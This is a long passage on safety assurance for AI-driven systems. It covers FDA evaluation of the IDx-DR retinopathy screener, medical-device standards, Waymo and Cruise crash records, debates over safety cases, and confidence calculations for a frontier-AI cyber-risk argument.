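The FDA authorised IDx-DR in April 2018. The FDA's decision summary, which the consultancy Innolitics reproduces on its *IDx-DR* page, limits the claim to roughly what the trial had tested. Health care providers may use the system to detect more than mild retinopathy in adults with diabetes who have not previously been diagnosed with retinopathy. They may use pictures from only one camera model, the Topcon NW400. The maker must provide a training programme for the people who take the pictures.

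The warnings cover what the trial could not support. For example, IDx-DR does not test for glaucoma, and it cleared six of the 11 participants whose pictures showed an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma. If the software returns no result, the provider must repeat the test or refer the patient to an eye specialist. If everyone in the last column of the table had gone to a specialist, 88% of people with the disease the software tests for would have been referred, along with 14% of those without it.

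The FDA judged that the probable benefits outweighed the probable risks, partly because of safeguards outside the software. Retinopathy progresses slowly, so a later screening can find a case that the first one missed. Patients should also continue to have their yearly eye examination.

Repeat screening and the yearly examination are both weaker safeguards than they look. In a separate study for the FDA, operators put 24 people through the whole procedure ten times each, and for 23 of them every usable result was the same. This consistency means that a second test the next day would probably repeat the first one's mistake. Repeat screening therefore helps only if the disease becomes easier to see before it does lasting harm. Many of the people IDx-DR is supposed to reach don't attend the yearly examination.

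### Performance outside the trial

*Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues, 2026) covers 875 patients at a German diabetes hospital. Staff could not obtain pictures from 92 of them, and the software rejected the pictures of another 228. Only 63.4% received a result, compared with 96.1% in the American trial.

Most of that gap may come from the procedure. In the trial, staff could try three times, widen the patient's pupils with eye drops, and try three more times. The German protocol allowed no drops, and no retakes after the software rejected a set of pictures, to imitate a busy clinic without an eye doctor. Only about 65% of the trial's participants needed no retries, which is close to the German figure. The German patients were also different: they were hospital inpatients aged 8 to 92, some already with advanced eye disease, and some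 of their pictures came from a second model of camera.

Failures were more common among older patients and those with narrow pupils. Patients with a result were 46 years old on average, while those without one averaged over 60. The software could grade only 32% of patients with pupils narrower than 3 millimetres. If the hospital had referred everyone without a result and everyone with moderate or severe retinopathy, it would have sent 54% of its patients to a specialist, two thirds of them because their pictures were unusable.

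Among the patients it graded, the software rated the disease as more severe than the examining eye doctor did in 41.0% of cases and less severe in 4.8%. In most of the underrated cases, a doctor who read the same photographs also underrated the disease, probably because the damage lay outside the picture. Human review of the photographs would therefore have caught few of these errors. Hunfeld and colleagues conclude that a physician should continue to supervise the system.

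A diagnostic AI's measured accuracy can depend as much on the grading criteria as on the patients. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence*, a review of AI for diabetic retinopathy, describes a Dutch study in which specialists graded images by two accepted sets of criteria. IDx-DR's sensitivity was 91% by one and 68% by the other. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Image Assessment Software*, a comparison with a rival product, IDx-DR found 141 of 142 patients who needed referral, but it flagged 332 people in all, so more than half of its positive results were wrong. These studies used different patients, cameras and definitions of disease, so their figures can't be averaged into a single true sensitivity.

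### Assuming that the software fails

A trial suits a component that gives a yes-or-no answer about a patient, but much medical software controls equipment, and its dangerous failures may be too rare for any trial to measure. Manufacturers address these failures through two international standards, ISO 14971 for risk management and IEC 62304 for the software life cycle. According to Innolitics, both are among the standards listed for a later AI system for retinopathy.

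Under ISO 14971, the manufacturer lists hazards, estimates the risk of each and compares it with criteria the manufacturer has set beforehand. To reduce a risk, it should first try to make the design inherently safe, then add protective measures such as alarms, and only then rely on warnings and training. If a risk is still too high and further reduction is impractical, the manufacturer may argue that the medical benefit outweighs it.

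Risk depends partly on probability, which is hard to estimate for software. IEC 62304 therefore requires manufacturers to assume, when they first classify software, that it will fail. Software belongs to class C if a failure could cause death or serious injury, class B if a failure could cause only a lesser injury, and class A if a failure can't lead to an unacceptable risk. The requirements for design documents and checks increase from class A to class C.

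Because the classification assumes that the software will fail, however well it is written, only safeguards outside the software can lower the class. An infusion pump, for example, delivers a drug into a patient's vein. If its software could command a fatal dose, the software belongs to class C. A separate valve that physically limits the flow could lower the class, provided the valve really is independent. Suppose the valve fails to stop 1 in 10,000 overdoses and half of those that get through cause serious harm. With software failure assumed certain, the estimated risk is 1 in 20,000 per use. The true risk is presumably far smaller, but the manufacturer can support this figure by testing the valve.

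Assuming that the AI always fails is less useful for a diagnostic system, because it discards everything the trial measured. If IDx-DR missed every case, only later examinations could detect the disease, and the device would serve no purpose. Its assurance argument therefore has to include the measured sensitivity as well as the safeguards outside the device. Automation bias can weaken those safeguards when they depend on people.

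### Explicit assurance cases

Most applications for medical devices contain the material of an assurance case without its structure, but infusion pumps are an exception. The FDA had received many reports of injuries and malfunctions involving these pumps, including alarm failures and overdoses, and manufacturers had recorded the cause of some as "unknown". Later analysis traced many of these to design faults. In January 2011 the FDA announced that it would try out assurance cases, beginning with infusion pumps.

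The FDA's *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* (2014) recommends that manufacturers submit a safety assurance case. The document is guidance, so a manufacturer may choose another approach that satisfies the law. The case has to address four broad hazards: errors in delivering the drug, the wrong drug, contamination, and physical injury. The FDA also lists pages of possible causes, such as a pump hanging so far above the patient that the drug flows in by gravity, or users ignoring warnings because there are too many.

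Arguments may be deterministic, probabilistic or qualitative. The FDA does not require a particular failure rate, but the manufacturer must justify its criteria for an acceptable safeguard. The FDA also recommends a separate argument, often called a confidence case, that the hazard analysis is complete. Its reviewers compare the manufacturer's arguments with reports from pumps already in use, which can supply defeaters that the manufacturer did not choose.

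England's health service requires safety cases for health IT systems. According to the NHS, manufacturers follow the standard DCB0129, and the hospitals and other organisations that deploy the software follow DCB0160. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* says that each manufacturer must appoint a clinical safety officer. The officer's tasks may include judging the evidence that clinical risks have been reduced or accepted, according to NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?*. For products that go through its central assurance process, NHS England asks for a risk management plan, a safety case report and a hazard log, which must track each hazard from detection to monitoring, according to its *Clinical Safety*.

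NHS Digital's *Clinical Safety Case Report* (2018), a published example of such a case, covers a standard for children's health records. It identifies seven hazards and calls the remaining risk tolerable, provided that the controls in the hazard log are successfully implemented. Suppliers and hospitals have to implement those controls, so the case depends heavily on the second standard. NHS England is now reviewing both the first and second standards.

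### Approval that survives an update

The FDA's decision on IDx-DR included a protocol that specified how large a change to the software would require a new application. A modified version needed its own clearance (FDA, 2021), and so did a later one (FDA, *IDx-DR v2.3*, 2022). Separate clearance keeps the evidence matched to the version, but it discourages developers from releasing improvements.

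A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA approve certain changes before the developer makes them. Congress gave the agency explicit authority to do this in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI devices two years later. In the plan, the developer describes the intended changes, sets out how it will collect data and retrain, test and release each new version, and assesses the benefits and risks of the changes. A new version can then go into use without another application, but only if it passes the agreed tests and keeps the device within its intended use.

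For an eye-screening system, a plan might allow retraining on pictures from a second camera. Detecting glaucoma would need a new application.

The certificate then depends on a test procedure as well as on a tested version, so the procedure deserves as much scrutiny as a trial. If a plan allows each version to be up to two percentage points less sensitive than the one before, sensitivity could fall from 87% to 77% over five updates. A fixed minimum sensitivity would prevent this. Repeated attempts also make it more likely that an inadequate version will pass. If each such version has a 2.5% chance of passing by luck and the developer tries 20 on independent samples, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. Reusing the same test patients doesn't solve the problem, because the developer gradually learns which versions do well on them.

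### Generative AI

Generative AI, which writes text or produces images, is harder to fit into this system. A summary of a consultation can omit an allergy, invent a dose, or get every fact right but emphasize the wrong ones. Such summaries cannot be sorted into true and false positives and negatives, so their sensitivity cannot be calculated. The underlying model may also belong to another company, which can change it without following the device maker's plan.

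Regulators began by applying their existing definitions. Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) said in March 2023 that a language model developed or adapted for a medical purpose is likely to count as a medical device, while a general-purpose model whose developer makes no medical claims is unlikely to. The classification therefore depends on the developer's stated purpose, even though patients can ask either model the same medical question. In September 2025 the MHRA announced a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in health care.

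In November 2024, the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, discussed how to evaluate and monitor generative AI devices. A year later, it discussed such devices for mental health. The committee advised the agency but did not set an accepted error rate. A developer with a narrow product, such as one that drafts reports on chest X-rays, could still define the serious errors in advance and have doctors count them. But an open-ended medical chatbot, like the general-purpose agents in the Princeton tests, lacks a fixed operational profile.

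### Weighing benefit or setting a limit

The case for medicine's approach is that refusing a device also harms people. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which eye doctors using a common examination method found only 33%, 34% or 73% of cases, measured against the same reference scale. A rule that no screening device may miss more than 1 case in 100 would have kept IDx-DR out of use and left patients with no examination or with one that misses more cases than IDx-DR does.

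Suppose 200 people in a district have undetected retinopathy. If half of them see an eye doctor who finds 73% of cases, 73 people learn of their disease. If IDx-DR reaches 180 of them and gives a result for all, it flags about 157. That is a large gain if they all see a specialist, but if only half do, about 78 people get a diagnosis, only about five more than with the eye doctor. The trial measured accuracy on the day of the test and did not follow patients to see whether they received treatment or kept their sight. MASAI's count of interval cancers came closer to measuring what happened to patients.

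The benefits and harms may also fall on different people. In this example, 23 people with the disease receive an all-clear. Some of them would otherwise have gone to an eye doctor, and they are worse off even if the district as a whole does better.

Aviation's fixed targets protect against this kind of trade. A passenger gains little from one more automated function on an aircraft that is already very safe, and a single failure can kill everyone on board. A fixed target also prevents a manufacturer from using an optimistic forecast of benefits to excuse a high failure rate, and it gives the makers of separate parts a shared limit on failures. However, it does not account for the harm people may suffer without the product, such as a patient with diabetes going blind.

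## Road records: automated vehicles

Automated vehicles can be compared with human drivers because governments already count deaths and injuries per mile. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far automated vehicles would have to drive to compare their death rate with that of human drivers. In 2013, US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. By the failure-free rule, a fleet needs about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. A hundred test vehicles averaging 25 mph day and night would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

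If one death occurs during testing, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, testers would have to observe 96 deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years of driving by the same hundred vehicles. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without an injury can support a claim about the injury rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety by test-driving alone before releasing the vehicles to the public.

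Since then, Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has driven a comparable distance, but with paying passengers on board. It added about 100 million driverless miles in the first half of 2026. At that pace, it would take 16 months to drive 275 million miles and 44 years to drive 8.8 billion.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's *Safety Impact* covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Atlanta, Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo's own researchers count every crash in which another road user or object touched a Waymo vehicle, whoever was at fault, unless the vehicle was in a valid parking space. They compare this count with an estimate of how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance, and they publish the data so that others can repeat the comparison. The last column below gives 95% intervals calculated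 from Waymo's counts, assuming the human figures are exact.

| Crashes | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Injury, at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94–98% |
| Injury, one vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |
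| Injury, involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |

The human figures come from police reports and mileage estimates for the same counties. Waymo's researchers leave out freeways. About 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so they raise the human injury rate to compensate. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. The researchers also give more weight to the districts where Waymo's cars drive most, because crashes are more frequent in busy parts of a city.

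The record includes fatal crashes, but Waymo does not list deaths separately, and the record is too short to judge them on their own. *Data*, a newspaper article on the Phoenix service, describes one such crash from September 2025, in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit him.

Human drivers in Waymo's cities are involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles on ordinary streets, so they would have been in about six over the distance Waymo's cars have driven. Suppose Waymo's cars had been in two. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would be in two or fewer about 6% of the time. Some kinds of non-fatal crash are also too rare to judge. Waymo's cars were in nine head-on crashes that set off an airbag, compared with an expected 13. The difference is not statistically significant.

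### Independent analyses

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, made its own comparison in a preprint, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The study covers about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers read the companies' descriptions of 736 incidents and judged that a reasonable person would not have told the police about 78% of them. They made these judgments instead of estimating how many crashes people leave unreported.

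That left 64 crashes of driverless Waymo cars, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers had (95% interval 60% to 75%). Injury crashes were 81% rarer, almost exactly Waymo's own result, but the two analyses used very different crash rates. For San Francisco, Waymo's human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles and IIHS's is 1.27. Waymo's figure includes unreported crashes and gives the busiest districts more weight, while IIHS's covers the whole urban area. IIHS also counts fewer of Waymo's own crashes. The estimated reduction depends heavily on matching the two counts. Comparing Waymo's full count with IIHS's human rate for all the cities would give a reduction of only about 55%, which would be unfair to Waymo because its count includes minor injuries that people rarely report and the benchmark leaves out.

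Empty cars also lower the injury rate. Nobody was inside 31 of the 64 Waymo cars, so fewer people could get hurt. But empty seats probably explain only a small part of the difference, because airbags in Waymo's cars deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and crashes in which airbags deployed fell about as much as injury crashes.

Critics also object to comparing automated vehicles with the average driver, who may be drunk, distracted or in an old car without automatic braking. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, partly addressed the objection about old cars. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than the overall driving population over 25.3 million miles, and 90% fewer than drivers of the latest generation of cars. Both benchmarks still include drunk and distracted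 drivers. Teoh and colleagues say that a vehicle is not "safe" merely because it crashes less often than human drivers.

Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, makes a different criticism. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports his view that overall safety figures can serve as publicity that plays down unusual cases, traffic jams and minor incidents. A company that publishes only averages, even accurate ones, leaves out much of what a safety case has to address.

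These results cover only Waymo's vehicles. Waymo is the only operator that publishes enough mileage for such a comparison, and US law doesn't require the others to do so. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types for every company that reports crashes to the federal government, but without mileage it cannot measure how often any company's vehicles crash. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS president David Harkey said that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but that current data collection isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

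### New cities and new software

A good average across five cities is weak evidence about a sixth. In Austin, Teoh and colleagues found a crash rate 3% higher than that of human drivers, based on only two crashes in just over half a million miles. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 21 million miles there, with 84% fewer injury crashes than its benchmark. The early figure was mostly noise, and a favorable figure from so few miles would have been just as noisy. In Atlanta, the newest city in Waymo's data, its cars have had no serious crashes in 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would be expected to have about two over that distance, but they would have none about 15% of the time.

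Software updates cause the same difficulty everywhere at once. Waymo combines all its software versions in one record, because dividing the miles would leave too few for each. If a new version went to the whole fleet, which drives about 3.9 million miles a week, Waymo could claim with 95% confidence that it causes fewer serious crashes than human drivers do after 14 million miles without one, or less than four weeks. Showing with the same confidence that the version is no worse than Waymo's own past record of three serious crashes would take about 270 million miles without one, or well over a year, and Waymo would probably have replaced the version long before then.

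Another gap is freeways, which Waymo's comparison excludes because its cars have driven few miles on them. *Data* reports that Waymo paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities in May 2026 to fix how its cars handled construction sites. Federal data showed no incidents involving Waymo cars at freeway construction sites in Phoenix, so a crash count would not have revealed the problem there.

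### The school buses

US drivers must usually stop when a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In September 2025, a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation the next month. Austin's school district counted 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars within a few months, and said that several happened after Waymo had updated its software to fix the problem. In December, Waymo issued a software recall for more than 3,000 vehicles.

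The cars had not hit any of the children, so these passes did not appear in the crash statistics. Nineteen passes without a collision are also too few to show that such passes are safe, because the chance of hitting a child each time could still be as high as about 1 in 7, at 95% confidence. Human drivers also pass school buses illegally, but Waymo's vehicles all run the same software, so the same error can recur across the whole fleet until the company corrects it.

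A developer can find this kind of fault by testing the situation itself. If Waymo staged 3,000 varied encounters with a stopped school bus and its cars stopped every time, it could claim a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. Ordinary driving in the same city might take years to produce that many encounters, and someone would still have to check the recordings for times a car passed a bus without crashing.

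### Staged deployment as a method of inference

Developers usually begin with a few vehicles on easy roads and expand if nothing goes wrong. Bishop and colleagues call the mathematical version of this practice "confidence bootstrapping". As Salako and Muhammad describe it, each period of safe operation supports a cautious prediction about a limited future period, which lets the developer contain the risk while there is still little evidence. The prediction uses conservative Bayesian inference, so the developer has to justify only a few starting beliefs.

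A simplified example shows how this works. Suppose a developer can justify 90% confidence that its vehicles will practically never cause a serious crash over the distances it plans, and can say nothing about the other 10%. After t miles without a serious crash, the chance of at least one in the next s miles is

$$\frac{(1-\theta)\left(e^{-rt}-e^{-r(t+s)}\right)}{\theta+(1-\theta)\,e^{-rt}}$$

where θ is the starting confidence, here 0.9, and r is the crash rate if the vehicles are bad. The developer doesn't know r, so it takes whichever value makes the result worst. If r were very high, the vehicles would almost certainly have crashed already. If it were very low, they would be unlikely to crash in the next stage either. The worst case lies in between and depends on the length of the next stage:

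| Length of the next stage | Highest chance of a serious crash during it |
|---|---|
| A tenth of the distance driven so far | 0.4% |
| The same as the distance driven so far | 2.6% |
| Ten times the distance driven so far | 7.3% |
| Any length, with no distance driven yet | 10% |

The developer can therefore double its total distance at each stage while keeping the chance of a serious crash in that stage at or below 2.6%. A company that moves from a small trial straight to a national service gets little benefit from the trial.

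Staging does not remove the original 10% doubt. If the vehicles are unsafe, a serious crash will happen eventually, but it is more likely to happen while the fleet is small, and the developer can then stop before there are more crashes. After a move to a snowy city or a major software update, the developer should start again with a small fleet unless it can argue separately that the earlier miles still count as evidence.

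There is disagreement about how cautious the deployment stages should be. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) points out that vehicles may improve faster if companies release them earlier, which could save more lives overall. It also warns that public anger over a crash by an immature system could halt the industry. Staged deployment gives up some of the early benefit to reduce that risk.

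### How the record enters a safety case

Waymo decides whether a new version is safe enough before releasing it, by comparing the version with acceptance criteria for the vehicle's design, its driving behaviour and its operation in service. The safety case has to show that there is no "unreasonable risk". Waymo does not use its crash record to make this decision, but the record later helps to check whether the process that approved earlier versions worked.

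Evidence from before release includes simulation. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of one driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These are Waymo's own simulations, and they provide little evidence about new kinds of crash that human drivers would not have.

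UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires the developer to write a safety case and have an independent assessor examine it. The standard sets no minimum mileage or acceptable crash rate. It lists many hazards and possible oversights, from unusual road users to maintenance faults, that the developer must address or justify leaving out.

UL 4600 also calls for safety performance indicators, measurements tied to particular claims in the case. For the claim "our cars stop for school buses", an indicator could be the number of illegal passes per 1,000 encounters, with a limit set in advance. If the cars exceed the limit, the developer has found a defeater and must correct the claim or the cars, even if nobody has been hurt. The overall crash rate is a poor indicator here because it would hardly change if the cars passed school buses illegally more often.

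Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, had to make its safety case without a driverless record, because it completed the case before starting driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston in 2025. The top-level claim is that its vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Five claims support it: the trucks are proficient in normal driving, fail safely, keep improving, withstand misuse and attack, and come from a trustworthy company. The last claim includes the company's safety culture and its openness with regulators. Aurora and Waymo have published the structure of their cases but not all the evidence, so outsiders can't judge how well the evidence supports each claim.

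### Cruise

A crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 showed why a claim about the company matters. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked but ran over her. Its software then misclassified the impact as a side collision, so the robotaxi tried to pull over instead of staying where it was, and dragged her about 20 feet.

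Cruise's first public statements did not mention the dragging. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that more than 100 employees knew about it before the company met California's Department of Motor Vehicles the next day. The staff at the meeting had planned to show a video instead of describing the dragging. Connection problems interfered with the playback, and nobody described to the officials what had happened.

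Three weeks after the crash, the department suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and Cruise soon stopped all driverless operation. The company later paid a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA for incomplete crash reports and a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

Nobody would have foreseen this from crash statistics. Another driver caused the first impact, and the event counts as one crash whether the robotaxi then stays still or drags someone. In its recall notice, Cruise estimated that its old software might cause a similar collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven about five million miles without a human driver, so by that estimate the chance of at least one such collision by then was between about 5% and 39%. A study from the same year had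 found that Cruise's cars crashed less often per mile than human ride-hail drivers, which may well have been true.

A safety case could have covered what the mileage did not, but it would have needed to claim both that the car stays still whenever someone may be underneath it and that the company gives regulators a full account of every serious crash. Cruise could have tested the first claim by staging collisions with dummies. To check the second claim, an assessor would have had to examine who in the company writes the crash reports and who can withhold them.

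### What the law requires

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes it a criminal offence to withhold safety information or give false information, with heavier penalties if this leads to a death or serious injury. The company behind an authorised vehicle stays responsible for how it drives, and the government must monitor whether authorised vehicles continue to meet its safety principles. The government planned to have the whole system running in the second half of 2027.

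A United Nations working party approved a draft regulation on automated driving systems in January 2026 and sent it to the UN's forum for vehicle rules, which was due to vote on it in June. The draft requires manufacturers to have an audited safety management system and to present a safety case. Before release, authorities check the claims in the safety case with tests on tracks and public roads. Once the vehicles are in service, manufacturers must monitor them and report safety problems.

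The British Act requires safety principles that aim for at least the standard of "careful and competent human drivers", which is stricter than the average in Waymo's comparison. Mileage records do not separate these drivers from everyone else, so their crash rate is unknown. Waymo also compares its software, in simulated conflicts, with a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the road. A regulator that relied on such a comparison would have to decide whether the model reacts as quickly as a real careful driver.

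## Studies of assurance cases: how far the argument can be trusted

UL 4600, the UN's draft regulation and England's health service all require developers to write safety cases, on the assumption that a written argument makes an unsafe system easier to identify. Buhl and colleagues report that most practitioners consider safety cases effective, but that there is little empirical evidence for or against this view.

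Practitioners' opinions are weak evidence of how far a safety case can be trusted. An engineer whose safety case contains a serious flaw will usually not find out, because most flawed cases don't lead to an accident. For the same reason, the question is hard to study by counting accidents.

### Leveson's criticism

The best-known critic is Leveson, whose Mars Polar Lander example shows how a reliable system can be unsafe. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she warned of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. A developer writing a safety case already has a conclusion to support. The shuttle's team could search its records for tests in which the camera worked and find hundreds, without asking what the records would look like if the camera were unsafe. Hobbs goes further in *Confirmation Bias within Safety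 Case Arguments* (2015), saying researchers have shown that writing a case free of this bias is extremely difficult, or even impossible.

Writing an assurance case can also take the place of safety work. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes a "paperwork culture" in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but spend little time making it safe. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) notes that Leveson's criticisms echo those of the inquiry into the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft.

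Leveson (2014) prefers rules that tell developers what to do. In a mailing-list debate titled *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, she wrote that confirmation bias doesn't affect a required process, because the developer only has to follow it and doesn't choose what to show the regulator.

Her 2011 paper also claimed that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson, who reviewed the paper for the consultancy Noetic Group, called this a bold statement. The comparison is weak support for her view, since the offshore industry adopted safety cases because of the Piper Alpha disaster, and drilling for oil at sea would be dangerous under any rules. A fair comparison would need similar platforms under different rules, or the same platforms before and after the rules changed.

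### The defenders' reply

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins argue that some of the objections rest on false premises, such as the idea that developers write safety cases only at the end of a project. They accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk, but point out that most other safety activities have not been shown to work or to be worth the cost either. For example, the aviation software standard DO-178C contains no evidence that meeting more of its objectives makes failures rarer. The lack of evidence for safety cases is therefore a poor reason to prefer a prescribed process.

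A prescribed process also leaves room for bias. In *NYTimes* (2014), a message in the same debate, Peter Ladkin of the University of Bielefeld asked why, if confirmation bias is such a problem, the engineers who approve aircraft designs on the FAA's behalf don't suffer badly from it. He meant this as a defence of safety cases, but the Boeing 737 MAX suggests that they may. Boeing followed a required process but still based its assessment of MCAS on an assumption about pilots that its own simulator test had contradicted. Under any set of rules, somebody has to classify each hazard, and that person can favour the convenient answer.

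A contributor to another thread, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014), knew of companies that presented the same case for the same equipment under both kinds of regime, and saw no systematic bias in how assessors treated it. This is one person's experience, and a bias that assessors share would be hard for any of them to see. Another point in the thread is that some systems turn out to be safe even though the argument for them is seriously flawed, so a bad safety case is a reason to withhold approval but doesn't prove that the system is dangerous.

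To settle the dispute, researchers could give two groups of reviewers the same evidence about the same systems, some with known faults, and give only one group the developer's argument. If Leveson is right, the group with the argument should approve more of the faulty systems.

### Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby designed their method, Assurance 2.0, partly to guard against confirmation bias. They value external reviewers, but observe that these reviewers usually see a case only occasionally, and mostly near the end. Assurance 2.0 therefore builds checks into every step of writing the case.

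One way to check an assurance case is to examine its reasoning. A step is deductive if the upper claim must be true whenever the claims below it are true, and inductive if they only make it likely. Suppose the shuttle's developer shows that each of 12 listed hazards is under control and concludes that the shuttle is safe. To make this step deductive, the developer must add the claims that the list is complete and that controlling each hazard separately controls them all together. The second claim is easy to forget. For example, braking hard for anything that resembles a pedestrian controls one hazard but makes it more likely that a lorry will hit the shuttle from behind.

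Writing down the missing claims gives a reviewer something specific to challenge, though it doesn't make the claims true. Bloomfield and Rushby want inductive steps used only where a deductive one seems impossible, with the gap clearly acknowledged. While a system is still in development, they suggest marking each gap with a side claim that amounts to "something missing here" and has no supporting evidence.

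Another check is on the evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby ask how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false, and suggest several ways to compare the two cases. One is a measure by the philosophers Kemeny and Oppenheim:

$$\frac{a-b}{a+b}$$

Here a is the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and b is the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. The result is close to 1 for strong evidence, 0 for worthless evidence and negative for evidence against the claim. Suppose a good classifier errs on 1 in 10,000 traffic lights and a bad one on 1 in 200. The good one has a 99% chance of classifying 100 lights without an error and the bad one has a 61% chance, so an error-free run of 100 lights scores only 0.24 as evidence that the classifier is good. An error-free run of 1,000 lights scores 0.99. Bloomfield and Rushby usually prefer "low", "medium" and "high" to numbers, since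 the main benefit comes from having to imagine that the claim is false.

The third check is the search for defeaters, which are doubts about the argument. The developer records every doubt and how it was resolved, much as engineers log hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby consider belief in the top-level claim justified once the developer has dealt with every doubt it has identified and no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. Small doubts may remain if the developer has examined and accepted them.

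This standard is reliable only if the search for doubts is thorough. A team that wants to launch next month has a motive to stop looking by then. Barrett and colleagues therefore recommend that people from outside the company review the case with the explicit goal of finding flaws.

Bloomfield and Rushby support Assurance 2.0 with practical experience and its fit to modern theories of justified belief. These are good reasons to try the method, but the experiment with two groups of reviewers would be as useful for it as for older kinds of assurance case.

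### Seven parts at 99.3%

Barrett and colleagues applied Assurance 2.0 to an argument that releasing a frontier AI model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The argument rests on two claims, that the model would not make attackers more capable of conventional cyberattacks in any realistic setting, even without safeguards, and that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack. For their calculation, they took a small seven-part fragment of the argument, in which every part has to hold.

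If the doubts about the parts are independent, the confidences multiply. To have 95% confidence in the whole fragment, the developer needs a confidence p in each part such that

$$p^7 = 0.95 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 0.95^{1/7} \approx 0.9927$$

If the developer doesn't know whether the doubts are independent, it can add them up instead. Seven equal doubts d may then total no more than 5%:

$$7d = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad d \approx 0.0071, \quad 1 - d \approx 0.9929$$

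Both methods give about 99.3%. They diverge as the doubts grow, and a full safety case can easily have a hundred parts:

| Confidence in each part | 7 parts, multiplied | 7 parts, doubts added | 100 parts, multiplied | 100 parts, doubts added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99% | 99% | 90% | 90% |
| 99.3% | 95% | 95% | 50% | 30% |
| 99% | 93% | 93% | 37% | 0% |
| 95% | 70% | 65% | 1% | 0% |
| 90% | 48% | 30% | 0% | 0% |

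A zero in the columns for added doubts means that the method can't guarantee any confidence, but the system may still be safe.

To justify 99.3% confidence, an expert could be wrong on only about 1 in 140 such judgements. Such accuracy may be possible for a claim like "the testers ran the right software", but Barrett and colleagues doubt that it is possible for uncertain future events, such as what attackers will manage to do with a model.

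They tried to make these judgements more reproducible with the Delphi method, in which several experts give estimates, see one another's reasoning and revise. They used language models as the experts. Anyone can repeat the procedure, which is an advantage over asking a colleague, but it can still produce a wrong estimate every time. Kim and colleagues found that models from different companies often choose the same wrong answer, so agreement among model "experts" is weaker evidence than it looks.

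### Two lines of support for one claim

Barrett and colleagues caution that their result depends on the structure of the fragment, and that separate lines of support for the same claim might improve it. Suppose a developer supports each of the seven parts in two ways, for example with tests of the model and with an analysis of what it learned in training. Each line alone gives 91.5% confidence. If they fail independently, both fail with probability

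$$0.085 \times 0.085 \approx 0.007$$

This leaves 99.3% for each part and so 95% for the fragment. Two fairly ordinary pieces of evidence together are as strong as one nearly perfect piece.

But the independence needs its own evidence. If both lines rely on the same mistaken idea of how hackers work, they will fail together. In the worst case, the second line adds nothing and confidence in each part falls back to 91.5%. Confidence in the fragment then drops to 54% if the parts' confidences are multiplied, or 40% if their doubts are added.

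Barrett and colleagues think putting a probability inside the claim might also help, though the decision-maker would then have to judge whether the weaker claim is good enough.

### Can anyone trust the calculated number?

Multiplying and adding are mathematically sound as long as their assumptions hold. Many other proposals for calculating confidence are more complicated. Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve of them in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. They looked for evidence that each technique worked, tried to reproduce its published example, and then altered the example to see whether the technique would give an implausible answer.

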